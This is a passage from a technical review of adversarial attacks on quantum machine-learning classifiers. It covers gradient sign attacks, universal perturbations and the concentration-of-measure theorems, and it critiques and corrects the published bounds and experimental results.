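The two gradients can have opposite signs. Suppose P(c) is 0.9, a pixel has amplitude 0.125, and its entry in Re(M^c)x is 0.10. The first formula gives a positive gradient, so the attack darkens the pixel. The second gives 0.10 − 0.1125, which is negative, so the attack brightens it. The second formula is correct when the encoding renormalises the image. It also gives the correct signs for the raw pixel values, because their gradient is the same vector divided by the length of the image vector.

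An attacker without a simulator can measure Re(M^c)x on a device. The attacker raises and lowers one amplitude by h, renormalises both vectors and runs a circuit for each to get two probabilities. The attacker then multiplies each probability by the squared length its vector had before renormalisation, takes the difference and divides by 2h. Because xᵀRe(M^c)x is quadratic, the result is the exact derivative for any h. This again takes two circuits per component.

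If the attacker can change the quantum state itself, the amplitudes may become complex. The gradient then has a second part, 2 Im(M^c x), for the imaginary components. An attacker who can only edit an image can't change those components.

### The algorithm, its targeted form and its iterated form

Lu and colleagues adapt FGSM to a trained quantum classifier as follows:

1. Take an input state, its correct label and a bound ε.
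2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the components of the state, keeping the trained parameters fixed.
3. For each component, set δᵢ to ε times the sign of its derivative.
4. Add δᵢ to the component.
5. Renormalise if necessary, and return the result as a data vector or as the equivalent state.

The targeted attack steps against the gradient of the loss for the wrong label the attacker wants. In the matrix formula, this becomes x* = x + ε sign(Re(M^t)x) for a target class t. Anil and colleagues mention that an untargeted attack can also work this way, with the least likely class as its target.

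In the quantum version of BIM (qBIM), Lu and colleagues divide ε by the number of steps, and they compute a new gradient and renormalise at every step.

In the one-qubit example, three steps of 0.1 reach the same input as one step of 0.3, because the derivative keeps its sign throughout. The two methods differ when the output oscillates within the budget. Suppose a circuit encodes x four times, so that f = cos(4x + 0.3), and the input is x = 0.25, where the output is again 0.27. One step of 0.9 takes x to 1.15 and the output to 0.19. The attack fails because the step passes over the region where the label is wrong. Nine steps of 0.1 enter that region on the first step and stay there, ending with an output of −0.99.

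Projected gradient descent (PGD), a closely related method, moves the input back within ε of the original after any step that takes it too far. Wendlinger and Tscharke's code does this by limiting each component of the perturbation to ±0.1, but their ten steps of 0.01 can't exceed 0.1, so the limit has no effect. The code doesn't limit the pixel values, so a dark pixel's value can become negative.

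PGD has to recompute the gradient at each step, but the formula in *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates it at the original input every time. Taken literally, the formula would repeat the same step in the same direction, which is no better than a single larger FGSM step. Razavi-Far and colleagues also mention a quantum version, TD-PGD, named after the trace distance.

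### Sign steps on gates and weights

Lu and colleagues also take sign steps in the angles of their simpler unitary perturbation, a layer of single-qubit rotations. The layer does nothing when all its angles ω are zero. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to ω at ω = 0, sets each angle to ε times the sign of the corresponding derivative, and applies the layer to the input state. The parameter-shift rule applies because the angles belong to ordinary rotations. It needs two circuits per angle, so a gradient over the 24 angles for eight qubits takes 48 circuits.

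The trainable layers of Lu and colleagues' classifier rotate each qubit about Z, then X, then Z again. If an attacker used the same sequence for the perturbation, the two Z angles would have identical derivatives at zero, and no angle would correspond to a rotation about Y. Y rotations may matter most for image data because, of the three, only they keep real amplitudes real. Using one rotation about each axis avoids both problems.

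Georgiou and colleagues use a more general quantum channel with adjustable parameters, which also starts as the identity. Their quantum FGSM first sets the parameters to a step size α times the sign of the gradient. It then uses a Schatten norm to measure how far the state has moved. If the distance reaches the budget ε, the algorithm halves all the parameters and checks again, up to a maximum number of times. If the state is still too far away after the last check, the algorithm leaves it unchanged.

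The budget therefore limits the change of state directly, whereas Lu and colleagues limit each angle. Halving is a coarse way to meet the budget. For small angles, the distance is roughly proportional to the parameters, so an attack that needed halving may use only about half its budget, and a finer search would use the rest.

Georgiou and colleagues tested the method on three-qubit states, with budgets from 0.001 to 0.01, measured by the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the original and perturbed states. For two pure states this norm equals the trace distance, so the fidelity stays at 0.9999 or higher and ⟨Z⟩ can change by at most 0.02. Such an attack can change the classification only of inputs that are almost exactly on the decision boundary. The experiment was meant to compare training and test errors under attack, so its results don't indicate how well stronger attacks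 would work.

*Quantum Adversarial Attacks* (Akter, Shahriar and colleagues, 2024) uses the name QFGSM for an attack that changes the model rather than the input. Its text describes an input perturbation, but its equations and algorithm add ε times the sign of the gradient to the classifier's trained weights and bias. The attacker therefore needs write access to the model, and the altered weights affect every later input.

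The one-qubit circuit shows why these attacks are easy to confuse. With an extra rotation R_Y(ω) between the encoding and the classifier, the output is cos(x + ω + θ). A data attack changes x, a state attack changes ω, and Akter and colleagues' attack changes θ, so all three have the same effect on this one input. In a larger circuit, their gradients and effects differ.

| Attack | What the sign step changes | What limits the change | What the attacker must control |
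|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, additive | Data components or amplitudes | ε per component | The data or the state preparation |
| Lu and colleagues, local rotations | Angles of inserted one-qubit gates | ε per angle | The state before it enters the classifier |
| Georgiou and colleagues | Parameters of an inserted channel | Schatten distance between the states | The state before it enters the classifier |
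| Akter and colleagues | Trained weights and bias | ε per parameter | The trained model |

Akter and colleagues' results are also weak evidence of vulnerability. They reduced a malware dataset from 69 features to 2 and trained quantum classifiers on 20 portions of it, from 5% of the data to all of it. Accuracy before the attack ranged from 38% to 68% and averaged 53%, while always choosing the larger class would give 52% on the full dataset. After the attack, accuracy averaged 36%. Their classifier adds the bias directly to ⟨Z⟩, so changing the bias alone moves every output by ε. That can flip many labels if the outputs were already close to the threshold, and they may well have been, because the classifier had learned so little.

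### The first simulated attacks

The founding results are Lu and colleagues' white-box simulations from 2020. The table lists their untargeted attacks on amplitudes, with the step sizes and fidelities they reported. In the third task, the classifier sorts simulated images of cold atoms by whether the atoms are in a topological phase, a state of matter that depends on a global property of the system.

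| Task | Accuracy before | Attack | Accuracy after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 9 | 98% | FGSM, step 0.03 | 0% | 0.901 |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 98% | BIM, 3 steps of 0.1 | 15.6% | 0.923 |
| Digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 | 91.6% | FGSM, step 0.05 | 0% | 0.528 |
| Digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 | 91.6% | BIM, 3 steps of 0.1 | 23.7% | 0.943 |
| Topological phases | about 90% | FGSM, step 0.03 | 6.3% | 0.952 |
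| Topological phases | about 90% | BIM, 3 steps of 0.01 | 31.6% | 0.988 |

Guessing between two digits would give 50% accuracy, so an accuracy of 0% means the classifier still responds to the images but the attack has reversed every correct answer. This is strong evidence that the gradient of a simulated quantum classifier points towards inputs that fool it, and the results on topological data extend the finding beyond handwritten digits.

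The results are less convincing as evidence that tiny changes are enough. A step of 0.03 per amplitude is large for a normalised image, and the four-digit attack changes the state substantially, with a fidelity of 0.528.

The table can't show whether FGSM or BIM is the stronger attack. BIM's three steps of 0.1 allow a total change of 0.3 per amplitude, ten times the FGSM step used on two digits, yet the BIM rows show less damage and higher fidelity. The stated step sizes probably don't mean the same thing for both methods. In a separate test on a 20-layer classifier, BIM reduced two-digit accuracy to zero after five steps, with average fidelity still above 0.73.

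For targeted attacks, Lu and colleagues used a 10-layer classifier of four digits and tried each digit as the target. The accuracy that remained was:

| Target digit | BIM, 3 steps of 0.05 | FGSM, step 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| 7 | 2.7% | 15.7% |
| 9 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Low accuracy means that few images kept their correct label, but the others didn't necessarily receive the target label. An attack that aims to turn a 1 into a 7 might produce a 9. Lu and colleagues interpret zero accuracy as showing that every image was classified as the target digit, but establishing that would require a separate count of the labels after the attack.

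In one example of a targeted attack, the classifier initially assigns a handwritten 1 a probability of about 0.41 of being a 1. After about six BIM steps, it assigns a higher probability to 3 than to 1. Guessing among four digits would give 0.25, so the classifier's confidence wasn't very high even before the attack.

Lu and colleagues also attacked a classifier of quantum data, the lowest-energy states of a chain of eight magnetic spins. The classifier told two magnetic phases apart with about 98% accuracy, and ten BIM steps of 0.05 reduced its accuracy to zero. For FGSM they tried steps from 0.1 to 1.0 per amplitude. Applying even the smallest of these to all 256 amplitudes gives a perturbation longer than the state vector, so these FGSM attacks are hardly small perturbations.

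Local rotations were less effective than changes to the amplitudes, a difference Lu and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of adjustable angles. Against the classifier of 1s and 9s, six BIM steps of 0.1 reduced accuracy to about 14%, while the average fidelity with the original state fell to 0.2. At that fidelity, the best measurement on a single copy can distinguish the altered state from the original about 95% of the time.

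## What has been proved about universal perturbations

The word "universal" covers two kinds of attack. A universal adversarial example is one perturbed input that fools several classifiers, which helps an attacker who doesn't know which classifier will receive it. A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change that makes a single classifier err on many inputs, so the attacker doesn't need a new gradient for each one.

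Gong and Deng (2021) state a theorem about each kind in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*. The theorems establish less than Razavi-Far and colleagues claim when they describe universal perturbations as "proven to exist" for quantum classifiers, and less than Anil and colleagues claim when they credit Gong and Deng with the theoretical proof for unitary ones.

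### Why random states lie near a decision boundary

Gong and Deng build on Liu and Wittek's result about a single classifier in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations* (2019). That result relies on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. If a region fills at least half of such a space, almost every point outside it lies very close to it. For example, a thin band around the equator holds most of the surface of a sphere with many dimensions, while on an ordinary globe the band would have to be wide.

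For a one-qubit readout of uniformly random n-qubit states, ⟨Z⟩ has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(2ⁿ+1), which is 0.062 at 8 qubits and 0.001 at 20. Nearly all random states therefore lie close to the threshold at ⟨Z⟩ = 0, whatever gates come before the measurement.

Liu and Wittek represent each input by a unitary matrix that prepares it from a fixed starting state. They draw this matrix from the Haar measure, the uniform distribution over unitary matrices. They measure how far apart two matrices are by the Hilbert–Schmidt distance, the square root of the summed squared magnitudes of the entries of their difference. If a region contains at least half of all the matrices under the Haar measure, the share of matrices further than ε from it is at most √2 exp(−ε²d/4), where d = 2ⁿ is the dimension.

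Let μ be the share of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. The proof widens this error region in two stages:

1. Widen it by slightly more than ε₁ = 2√(ln(√2/μ)/d). The widened region now fills more than half of the space. Otherwise the remainder would fill at least half, and more than a share 1−μ of all points would lie within this distance of it. Some errors would have to be among them, but the remainder contains only points further than that from every error.
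2. Widen it again by ε₂ = 2√(ln(√2/(1−R))/d). By the concentration inequality, it now fills at least a share R of the space.

Therefore, at least a fraction R of inputs have an error within distance ε = ε₁ + ε₂. For μ = 0.02 and R = 0.5, ε is 0.39 at 8 qubits and 0.006 at 20. The argument doesn't depend on the circuit or its training, but it requires μ > 0.

Liu and Wittek give a smaller value, ε² = (4/d) ln[2/(μ(1−R))], which yields 0.29 and 0.0045. They add the squares of the two stages instead of the stages themselves. Liao and colleagues give the correct sum. The error makes ε too small by a factor of at most √2, so it doesn't affect the exponential decline.

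The scale of the distance matters more when reading these numbers. Liu and Wittek call their distance normalised, but their formula doesn't divide by the dimension, so the largest possible distance is 2√d, which is 32 at 8 qubits. Dividing by √d would reduce the maximum to 2 and turn 0.39 into 0.024.

### From unitary matrices to quantum states

A classifier receives only the state that a matrix prepares. Changing the matrix by ε moves the state's amplitude vector by at most ε, so the distance from a typical random state to an error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, or 2^(−n/2). Liu and Wittek claim a faster rate of 1/d, or 2^(−n), and the review *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (2023) repeats this claim.

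The faster rate depends on an invalid step. Liu and Wittek assume that if two matrices produce states with overlap c, the squared distance between the matrices is at least 2d(1−c). This would hold if every other basis state had to move as far as the input, but a matrix can rotate the input and leave almost every other basis state unchanged. A rotation by 0.2 radians in a single plane gives a squared distance of 4(1−cos 0.2), or 0.08, whereas their inequality would require at least 10.2 at 8 qubits.

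Liao and colleagues use the same step in a corollary about states, and the one-qubit readout provides a counterexample, which appears in neither paper. For 20 qubits and two equally large classes, the corollary implies that changes with a trace norm of about 0.00001 can flip the labels of at least half of all random states. But a change can flip a label only if its trace norm is at least |⟨Z⟩|, and fewer than 1% of random 20-qubit states have |⟨Z⟩| that small.

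The correction also lowers Liu and Wittek's estimate of how many copies of a state a defence would need. In their scenario, Alice orders copies of a known state from Bob and tests whether he has altered them. They conclude that she needs on the order of d⁴ copies to rule out a harmful change. With the slower rate, the same reasoning gives on the order of d², which is still exponential in the number of qubits.

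### One input that fools several classifiers

For k classifiers, Gong and Deng's Theorem 1 guarantees a universal adversarial risk of at least R₀ if

ε² ≥ (4/d) ln[2k/(μ_min(1−R₀))]

Here μ_min is the smallest of the classifiers' error shares, and ε is again the Hilbert–Schmidt distance between unitary matrices, with a maximum of 2√d. The proof has three steps:

1. Apply the single-classifier result to each classifier. For a given ε, it limits the share of inputs that have no error of that classifier within reach.
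2. Add up these shares. If each is at most (1−R₀)/k, their sum is at most 1−R₀, so at least a share R₀ of inputs are within reach of an error of every classifier.
3. Put (1−R₀)/k into the single-classifier formula in place of 1−R, and use μ_min for every classifier. This brings the factor k into the logarithm.

With k = 8, μ_min = 0.02 and R₀ = 0.5, 93.75% of inputs must lie within ε of an input that each classifier gets wrong, though this input can differ between classifiers. The logarithm is ln 1600 ≈ 7.38, so ε is about 0.34 for 8 qubits and 0.005 for 20.

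The required ε grows slowly with the number of classifiers, k, because k appears only in a logarithm. At 8 qubits, a thousand classifiers would raise ε from 0.34 to 0.44. Gong and Deng's summary, that an increase of order ln k/2ⁿ in the perturbation strength is enough, is correct only for ε². At 20 qubits, going from one classifier to eight adds 4 ln 8/2²⁰, about 0.000008, to ε², while ε grows by 0.0008. For a fixed number of classifiers, the increase in ε shrinks as 2^(−n/2), not as 2^(−n).

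The formula also has the same error as the single-classifier proof. Adding the two stages correctly raises ε to 0.48 at 8 qubits and 0.0075 at 20 qubits.

A more serious problem is the definition of universal risk. Gong and Deng count an input as vulnerable if each classifier misclassifies some point within ε of it, but the point can differ between classifiers. Suppose one classifier errs only to the left of an input and another only to the right. An attacker can perturb the input to fool either one, but no single perturbation fools both. Gong and Deng note that their theorem holds even if the classifiers have no errors in common, in which case no universal adversarial example exists.

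The supplement includes a version that avoids this problem by treating the inputs that all k classifiers misclassify as the error region of a single classifier. Any input within ε of this region has one perturbed version that fools every classifier. The single-classifier formula then applies, with μ replaced by the share of inputs that all k classifiers misclassify.

If eight classifiers each misclassify 2% of inputs and their errors are independent, the share of inputs that all eight misclassify is only 0.02⁸, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table compares this case with the others, using R = R₀ = 0.5 throughout.

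| Guarantee | ε at 8 qubits | ε at 20 qubits |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, formula as printed | 0.29 | 0.0045 |
| One classifier, stages added correctly | 0.39 | 0.0060 |
| Eight classifiers, formula as printed | 0.34 | 0.0053 |
| Eight classifiers, stages added correctly | 0.48 | 0.0075 |
| Eight classifiers with independent errors, one shared adversarial input | 0.83 | 0.013 |

Even in the last row, the required distance falls exponentially with the number of qubits. Real classifiers probably share more errors than independent ones would. Gong and Deng's eight simulated classifiers all misclassified the same 5 of 100 test states before any attack. But these were ground states of a magnetic spin chain, so the share of common errors among uniformly random states may not be 5%.

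### One unitary applied to every input

Theorem 2 concerns a single unitary perturbation applied to m uniformly random inputs. With probability at least 1−δ, the share of perturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong differs from μ by at most

√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

A fixed unitary moves individual states but leaves a uniform distribution uniform, just as turning a globe doesn't change the chance that a randomly chosen spot is in an ocean. The average risk is therefore still μ after the perturbation, which is a limit on the attack rather than a proof that it works.

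A finite sample can deviate from this average. For 100 inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.14, so a classifier with μ = 0.02 could err on as many as 16% of the perturbed inputs. For 10,000 inputs, the limit falls to 3.4%. These limits assume that the attacker chooses the unitary before seeing the inputs. An attacker who knows the sample can tailor the unitary to it and may do much better. For example, if the classifier misclassifies any state, some unitary moves a single known input to that state.

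The result also depends on what counts as an error. Gong and Deng compare the classifier's label with the true label of the perturbed state. A practical attack tries to change the classifier's label while the original label remains correct. If errors are counted against the original label, a fixed unitary can raise the average risk. Suppose the correct label is the sign of ⟨Z⟩ on one qubit and the classifier reads it perfectly. An X gate on that qubit, which swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, reverses every label the classifier assigns. Gong and Deng would count no errors, because the true label of each state has changed too.

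An X gate is far from the identity, so it isn't a small perturbation. If the attacker instead rotates the measured qubit by 0.2 radians about the Y axis, the label changes for 0.2/π, or 6.4%, of random states. This share is the same at 8 qubits and at 20. Concentration of measure helps an attacker who can choose a direction for each state, but a fixed rotation moves some states towards the boundary and others away from it. Real data can be more vulnerable, because if the encoded images of one digit lie close together, one rotation might carry most of them across the boundary.

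The second half of Theorem 2 is a lower bound on μ, averaged over possible true labellings and training sets:

average risk ≥ 1 − d′(N² + d + 1)/(d(d+1))

Here d′ is the number of labels and N the number of training samples. For 10 labels and 8 qubits, the bound is 0.012 with 79 samples. With 80 or more it is negative and gives no information. With two labels, it becomes negative at 181 samples. For a training set as large as Lu and colleagues' 11,633 images of two digits, it is negative for any number of qubits below 15.

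The bound is wrong when there is very little training data. For two labels, 8 qubits and no training samples, it gives an average risk of at least 99.2%, but random guessing is wrong only half the time. Gong and Deng call the bound a "loose estimation", but it is invalid here because a lower bound cannot exceed the true value.

Gong and Deng's proof starts from a theorem about how well a circuit can learn to reproduce a full d-dimensional output state. It then wrongly assumes that a correct label implies a substantial overlap with the correct output state. Two states can agree on the qubit that carries the label and still be perfectly distinguishable on the others, so the proof doesn't establish that the average risk approaches 100% as the number of qubits grows. Neither half of Gong and Deng's theorem includes a perturbation size, so it can't show that a small universal perturbation exists.

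### One vector added to every image

Anil and colleagues prove that universal perturbations exist for amplitude encoding, where the attacker adds the same vector p to every normalised image before the software renormalises it. If p is much longer than the image, the renormalised sum points almost in the direction of p, so every image gets the label the classifier would give p itself. For a balanced dataset with k classes, the error rate is then (k−1)/k if the classifier was perfect before the attack.

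The proof first shows that the perturbed and renormalised image lies within √(2−2√(1−1/‖p‖²)) of the unit vector along p, for any p longer than the image. It then bounds how much a class probability can differ between two unit vectors a distance η apart:

|change in P(c)| ≤ d(η² + 2η)

Let g be the gap between the two highest class probabilities when the classifier receives p alone. The guarantee holds if

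‖p‖ ≥ 2/(η_c√(4−η_c²)), with η_c = √(1+g/(2d)) − 1

For d = 256 and g = 0.5, η_c is 0.00049. The perturbation must therefore be about 2,000 times as long as the image.

Most of this length comes from the unnecessary factor d. Anil and colleagues introduce it by bounding the largest eigenvalue of the matrix M^c by the sum of all its eigenvalues, which can be as large as d. But x†M^c x is a probability for every unit vector x, so no eigenvalue can exceed 1. Using this tighter bound, which is not in their paper, replaces d by 1 in both formulas. This raises η_c to 0.118 and cuts the required length from about 2,000 to about 8.5.

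Using the trace distance gives an even better result. The perturbed state is within trace distance 1/‖p‖ of the state along p, and the gap between two class probabilities can shrink by at most twice that distance. It is therefore enough for p to have length 2/g (4 in this example).

Even so, the perturbation is much larger than the input. If p is uncorrelated with the image, the fidelity between the original and perturbed states is about 0.06 at length 4 and 0.014 at length 8.5. It may also be impossible to produce such a perturbation by editing pixels. For the earlier example image of length 8, changing every pixel by the full range from black to white adds a vector of length 16, only twice the image's length.

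A second theorem covers shorter perturbations, but it guarantees the label only for images that already point in nearly the same direction as p. For a step of relative length 0.48, or 0.03 per amplitude, the cosine between the image and p must be at least 0.985, even with the improved constant. Anil and colleagues stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so much smaller universal perturbations may exist, and they search for them by simulation. Dowling and colleagues derive guarantees against universal attacks for circuits with sufficiently chaotic dynamics.

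### Why real data may behave differently

The main objection to the concentration results is that nobody classifies uniformly random states. Encoded images occupy a tiny part of the state space, and Gong and Deng acknowledge that this might make a defence possible. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* also notes that meaningful data need not show concentration of measure.

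Trained classifiers can also place real inputs far from the threshold. Lu and colleagues' example digits have 78% confidence, which would correspond to ⟨Z⟩ = 0.56 in a one-qubit readout. Across uniformly random 8-qubit states, that value would be about nine standard deviations from the mean of zero.

Liao and colleagues examine the objection, pointing out that most states correspond to no real image, so their true labels are unclear. They therefore study prediction changes, in which an attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's label, whatever the correct label is. For uniformly random unitaries, they find the same exponential decline, provided no single class fills the whole space.

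This condition limits what the theorem can show about images. Suppose a classifier has one class for images of 0, one for images of 1, and a third for everything else. With one qubit per pixel, encoded images are product states, meaning the qubits aren't entangled. Product states have zero probability under the uniform distribution, so the third class has probability one and the theorem doesn't apply. If the classifier instead divides the space evenly between 0 and 1, the theorem applies, but it gives the risk for a random unitary, not for an image of a digit.

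Liao and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a model of real data. A generator, such as a trained neural network, turns a list of independent, normally distributed numbers into an image, and the encoding turns the image into a state. They assume the generator is smooth, meaning that a small change in these numbers makes only a limited change in the image.

The normal distribution also has a concentration property, but it doesn't become stronger with more latent numbers. If no class contains more than half of the images, a step of length 1.36 in the latent numbers is enough to change the label of at least half of all images. The smoothness of the generator and the encoding determines how far this step can move the quantum state. Liao and colleagues find that this distance falls as 1/√n when each of n pixels has its own qubit and the total change in pixel values is fixed. Halving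 the distance therefore takes four times as many pixels, while under the uniform distribution it takes only two more qubits.

The theorem gives an upper limit on robustness, and the 1/√n rate describes how low this limit can fall. Actual robustness can be much smaller, so the theorem doesn't prove that real classifiers become vulnerable only slowly. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that some classical neural networks have a robustness 10 to 100 times below the corresponding limit. Their result removes the reason to expect an exponential decline for such data, but it doesn't rule one out.

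The rate also depends on Liao and colleagues' assumption that the total change in pixel values stays fixed as n grows. If the extra pixels come from photographing the same scene at higher resolution, a change in the scene affects proportionally more pixels, so the total grows with n and the upper limit need not fall. The 1/√n rate also doesn't carry over to amplitude encoding, which they don't analyse.

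Liao and colleagues propose placing a filter before the classifier to guarantee a minimum size for any successful attack. The filter measures each qubit separately over many copies of the input, finds the image whose encoding best fits the results, and passes a fresh encoding of that image to the classifier. An attack then succeeds only if it changes the fitted image enough to change the label. For 256-pixel images, if the nearest image with a different label is at a trace norm of 1 from the original, no change with a trace norm below about 0.0005 can succeed.

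## Constructing universal perturbations for two and four classes

An attacker can search for a universal perturbation by collecting labelled inputs, applying the same perturbation to each, and adjusting it to raise the trained classifier's average loss. This requires the same white-box access as an input-specific attack, plus a representative sample of the data. The attacker can then apply the perturbation to new inputs without knowing their labels.

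The main methods differ in what they adjust and how they keep the change small:

| Method | What the attacker adjusts | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled sign step | One vector added to every input | ε per component |
| Universal qBIM | Angles of one layer of single-qubit gates | Angles close to zero |
| QuGAP-A | Weights of a neural network that outputs one vector | ε per component |
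| QuGAP-U | Angles of a deep quantum circuit | A penalty for lost fidelity |

### The sign of a pooled gradient

The simplest method averages the loss gradients of N inputs and takes the sign of each component:

δ = ε sign[(1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ)]

Among perturbations that change each component by at most ε, ε times the sign of the mean gradient raises the average loss most, to first order. But gradient components with opposite signs partly cancel in the mean, so a universal step is usually weaker than a separate step for each input. Suppose two images have gradients (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.2, 0.3). The mean is (0.1, −0.2, 0.2), so the attacker adds (ε, −ε, ε) to both images. The loss rises by 0.6ε for the first image and 0.4ε for the second, while separate sign steps would raise it by 0.6ε for each.

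### The (k − 1)/k ceiling and how to exceed it

Suppose the data contain k equally common classes and the classifier labels every input correctly. If a perturbation pushes every input into one class, the inputs that already belonged there keep their correct label. They make up 1/k of the data, so the misclassification rate is 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two classes and 75% for four. With unequal classes, the rate is 1 minus the target class's share of the correctly classified inputs, so the attacker misclassifies the most inputs by targeting the class with the smallest share.

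A perturbation that swaps two classes can exceed this ceiling, because it makes every label wrong. An added vector can't swap the classes of a linear two-class classifier, since it shifts every input's score by the same amount. But with amplitude encoding, the decision is quadratic in the pixel values and can have two thresholds. Suppose a classifier compares one pixel with another that is always white, and assigns class A if the first pixel is below 0.2 or above 0.4, and class B in between. If the first pixel is 0.1 in every A image and 0.3 in every B image, adding 0.15 to it gives 0.25 and 0.45, which reverses every label.

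If a two-class classifier measures one of the qubits that carry the data, there is always a unitary perturbation that reverses every label. The attacker applies the classifier's gates, then an X gate on the qubit to be measured, then the inverse of the classifier's gates. When the classifier runs, its gates cancel the inverse, so it measures the flipped qubit.

This reversal can greatly reduce the fidelity. Turning ⟨Z⟩ into −⟨Z⟩ requires a trace distance of at least |⟨Z⟩|, so the fidelity can't exceed 1 − ⟨Z⟩². That limit is 0.69 for ⟨Z⟩ = 0.56, but 0.97 for ⟨Z⟩ = 0.17. An X gate applied to the one-qubit state R_Y(1.4)|0⟩ reverses its label and reaches the second limit, even though the gate is far from the identity. Swapping classes can therefore leave the fidelity high when the classifier only slightly favours the correct labels.

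### One perturbation for two tasks

In *Universal adversarial perturbations for multiple classification tasks with quantum classifiers*, Qiu (2023) used a pooled sign step to attack two unrelated tasks: distinguishing the digits 1 and 9, and distinguishing medical images of hands and breasts. Qiu first merged the two classifiers by training a single 12-qubit, 20-layer circuit on one task after the other.

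The circuit reached 97.6% accuracy on the digits. Ordinary training on the medical images could then have overwritten the parameters that mattered for the digits, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, Qiu used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Iᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on the medical images and θ_A contains the parameters learned from the digits. The Fisher information Iᵢ estimates how much the digit predictions depend on parameter i, so changes to the important parameters are penalised most heavily. With λ = 750, the merged classifier reached 94.5% on the digits and 92.0% on the medical images.

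Qiu then averaged the gradients of 400 images, 200 from each task, and applied the sign of the average in 30 steps with a total strength of 0.02. The algorithm computes the average once, on the unperturbed images, so every step goes in the same direction. Average accuracy fell from 93.3% to 28.5%, with a fidelity of 0.79. Accuracy was 24.5% on the digits and 32.5% on the medical images.

If the classes in each task were the same size, pushing every image into one class would have left accuracy at 50%. The perturbation must therefore have moved images from both classes across the boundary in opposite directions.

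The merged classifier's low confidence makes this less surprising. Its loss before the attack was about 0.62, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.54 for the correct class, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In the successful adversarial examples that Qiu displays, the classifier seems to assign the wrong label a probability of only 0.51 to 0.52.

The attack also worked on a quantum convolutional neural network, a circuit that reduces the number of active qubits in stages. Average accuracy fell from 91% to 34%, with a fidelity of 0.815. Another test combined digit classification with sorting 12-qubit quantum states into two phases. Average accuracy fell from 98% to 20.3%, though the fidelity was only 0.63. Accuracy on the digits fell to 4%, which means that almost all their labels were swapped.

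Qiu's algorithm measures success on the same images it uses to compute the gradient. The perturbation has 4,096 adjustable amplitudes but is fitted to only 400 images, so it may partly fit those images and work less well on new ones. Because the classifiers are merged, the experiment also doesn't show that one perturbation can fool two separately trained circuits.

### A layer of small rotations

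Gong and Deng's universal version of qBIM inserts one layer of single-qubit gates between the encoded data and the trained classifier. The algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to the layer's angles and adjusts the angles with a step size of 0.02. It keeps the gates close to the identity and leaves the classifier's parameters fixed.

Gong and Deng show a 1 and a 9 that a quantum convolutional network misclassifies after the same perturbation is applied to both. The perturbed images have a fidelity of about 78% with the originals, and Gong and Deng acknowledge that the change is visible, although a person can still read the digits. The two images show that one perturbation can cause errors in both classes, but they don't give a success rate for the whole digit dataset.

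Gong and Deng attacked the full test set of ground states of a spin chain. Accuracy fell quickly and then levelled off near 0.5, even as the loss kept rising. They say this agrees with their theorem about a fixed unitary, but the theorem predicts far fewer errors. If a classifier errs on 5% of uniformly random states, the theorem would limit its error rate on 100 perturbed states to about 19%, with 95% confidence. Ground states aren't uniformly random, and the attacker fits the perturbation to them.

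A simpler explanation is that the perturbation pushes nearly every state into one phase. The loss can then rise without any further change in accuracy. Suppose the probability of the correct phase falls from 0.4 to 0.1 for half of the states and rises from 0.6 to 0.9 for the other half. Accuracy stays at 50%, but the average cross-entropy rises from 0.71 to 1.20.

Gong and Deng also searched for universal adversarial examples, where each input gets its own perturbation and qBIM maximises the sum of the classifiers' losses. They targeted two convolutional networks and six layered circuits with 5 to 10 layers. One altered image of a 1 and one of a 9 each fooled all eight classifiers, with a fidelity of about 96%.

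In the spin-chain task, they attacked groups of three classifiers. At a perturbation strength of 0.18, 37% of the test states fooled every classifier in a group. This share probably includes the few states that all eight classifiers mislabelled before any attack.

### A neural network that generates an added vector

Anil and colleagues call their framework QuGAP, short for quantum generative adversarial perturbation. The additive version, QuGAP-A, trains an ordinary neural network to output a universal perturbation:

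1. Feed a random vector of 256 numbers into the network, which outputs one value per pixel.
2. Scale the output so that no component exceeds ε, and add it to a training image.
3. Encode the result and run the trained quantum classifier.
4. Compute the fooling loss L_fool, which is minus the cross-entropy for the true labels, summed over the images.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower L_fool, and repeat with other images.

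The attacker needs the classifier's gradients only while training the network. Anil and colleagues therefore call the attack semi-white-box, although the same is true of any universal perturbation computed in advance. The network has about 1.3 million weights but ultimately produces a single list of 256 numbers. They don't compare the network with a pooled sign step or with adjusting those numbers directly, so it's unclear how much it helps.

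They tested QuGAP-A on 16×16 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The two-class tasks used the digits 0 and 1, or T-shirts and trousers, with circuits of 10 and 20 layers. The four-class tasks added the digits 2 and 3, or pullovers and dresses, with circuits of 20, 40 and 60 layers. Before the attack, two-class accuracy was about 100% on MNIST and 94% on Fashion-MNIST, and four-class accuracy was about 94% and 88%.

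The misclassification rate, which counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, rose with ε. It levelled off near 50% for two classes and 75% for four, as would be expected if nearly every image ends up in one class. Anil and colleagues also pushed the four-class images towards a chosen class, either the digit 2 or trousers. The rates were similar to those of the untargeted attack, which is consistent with this explanation.

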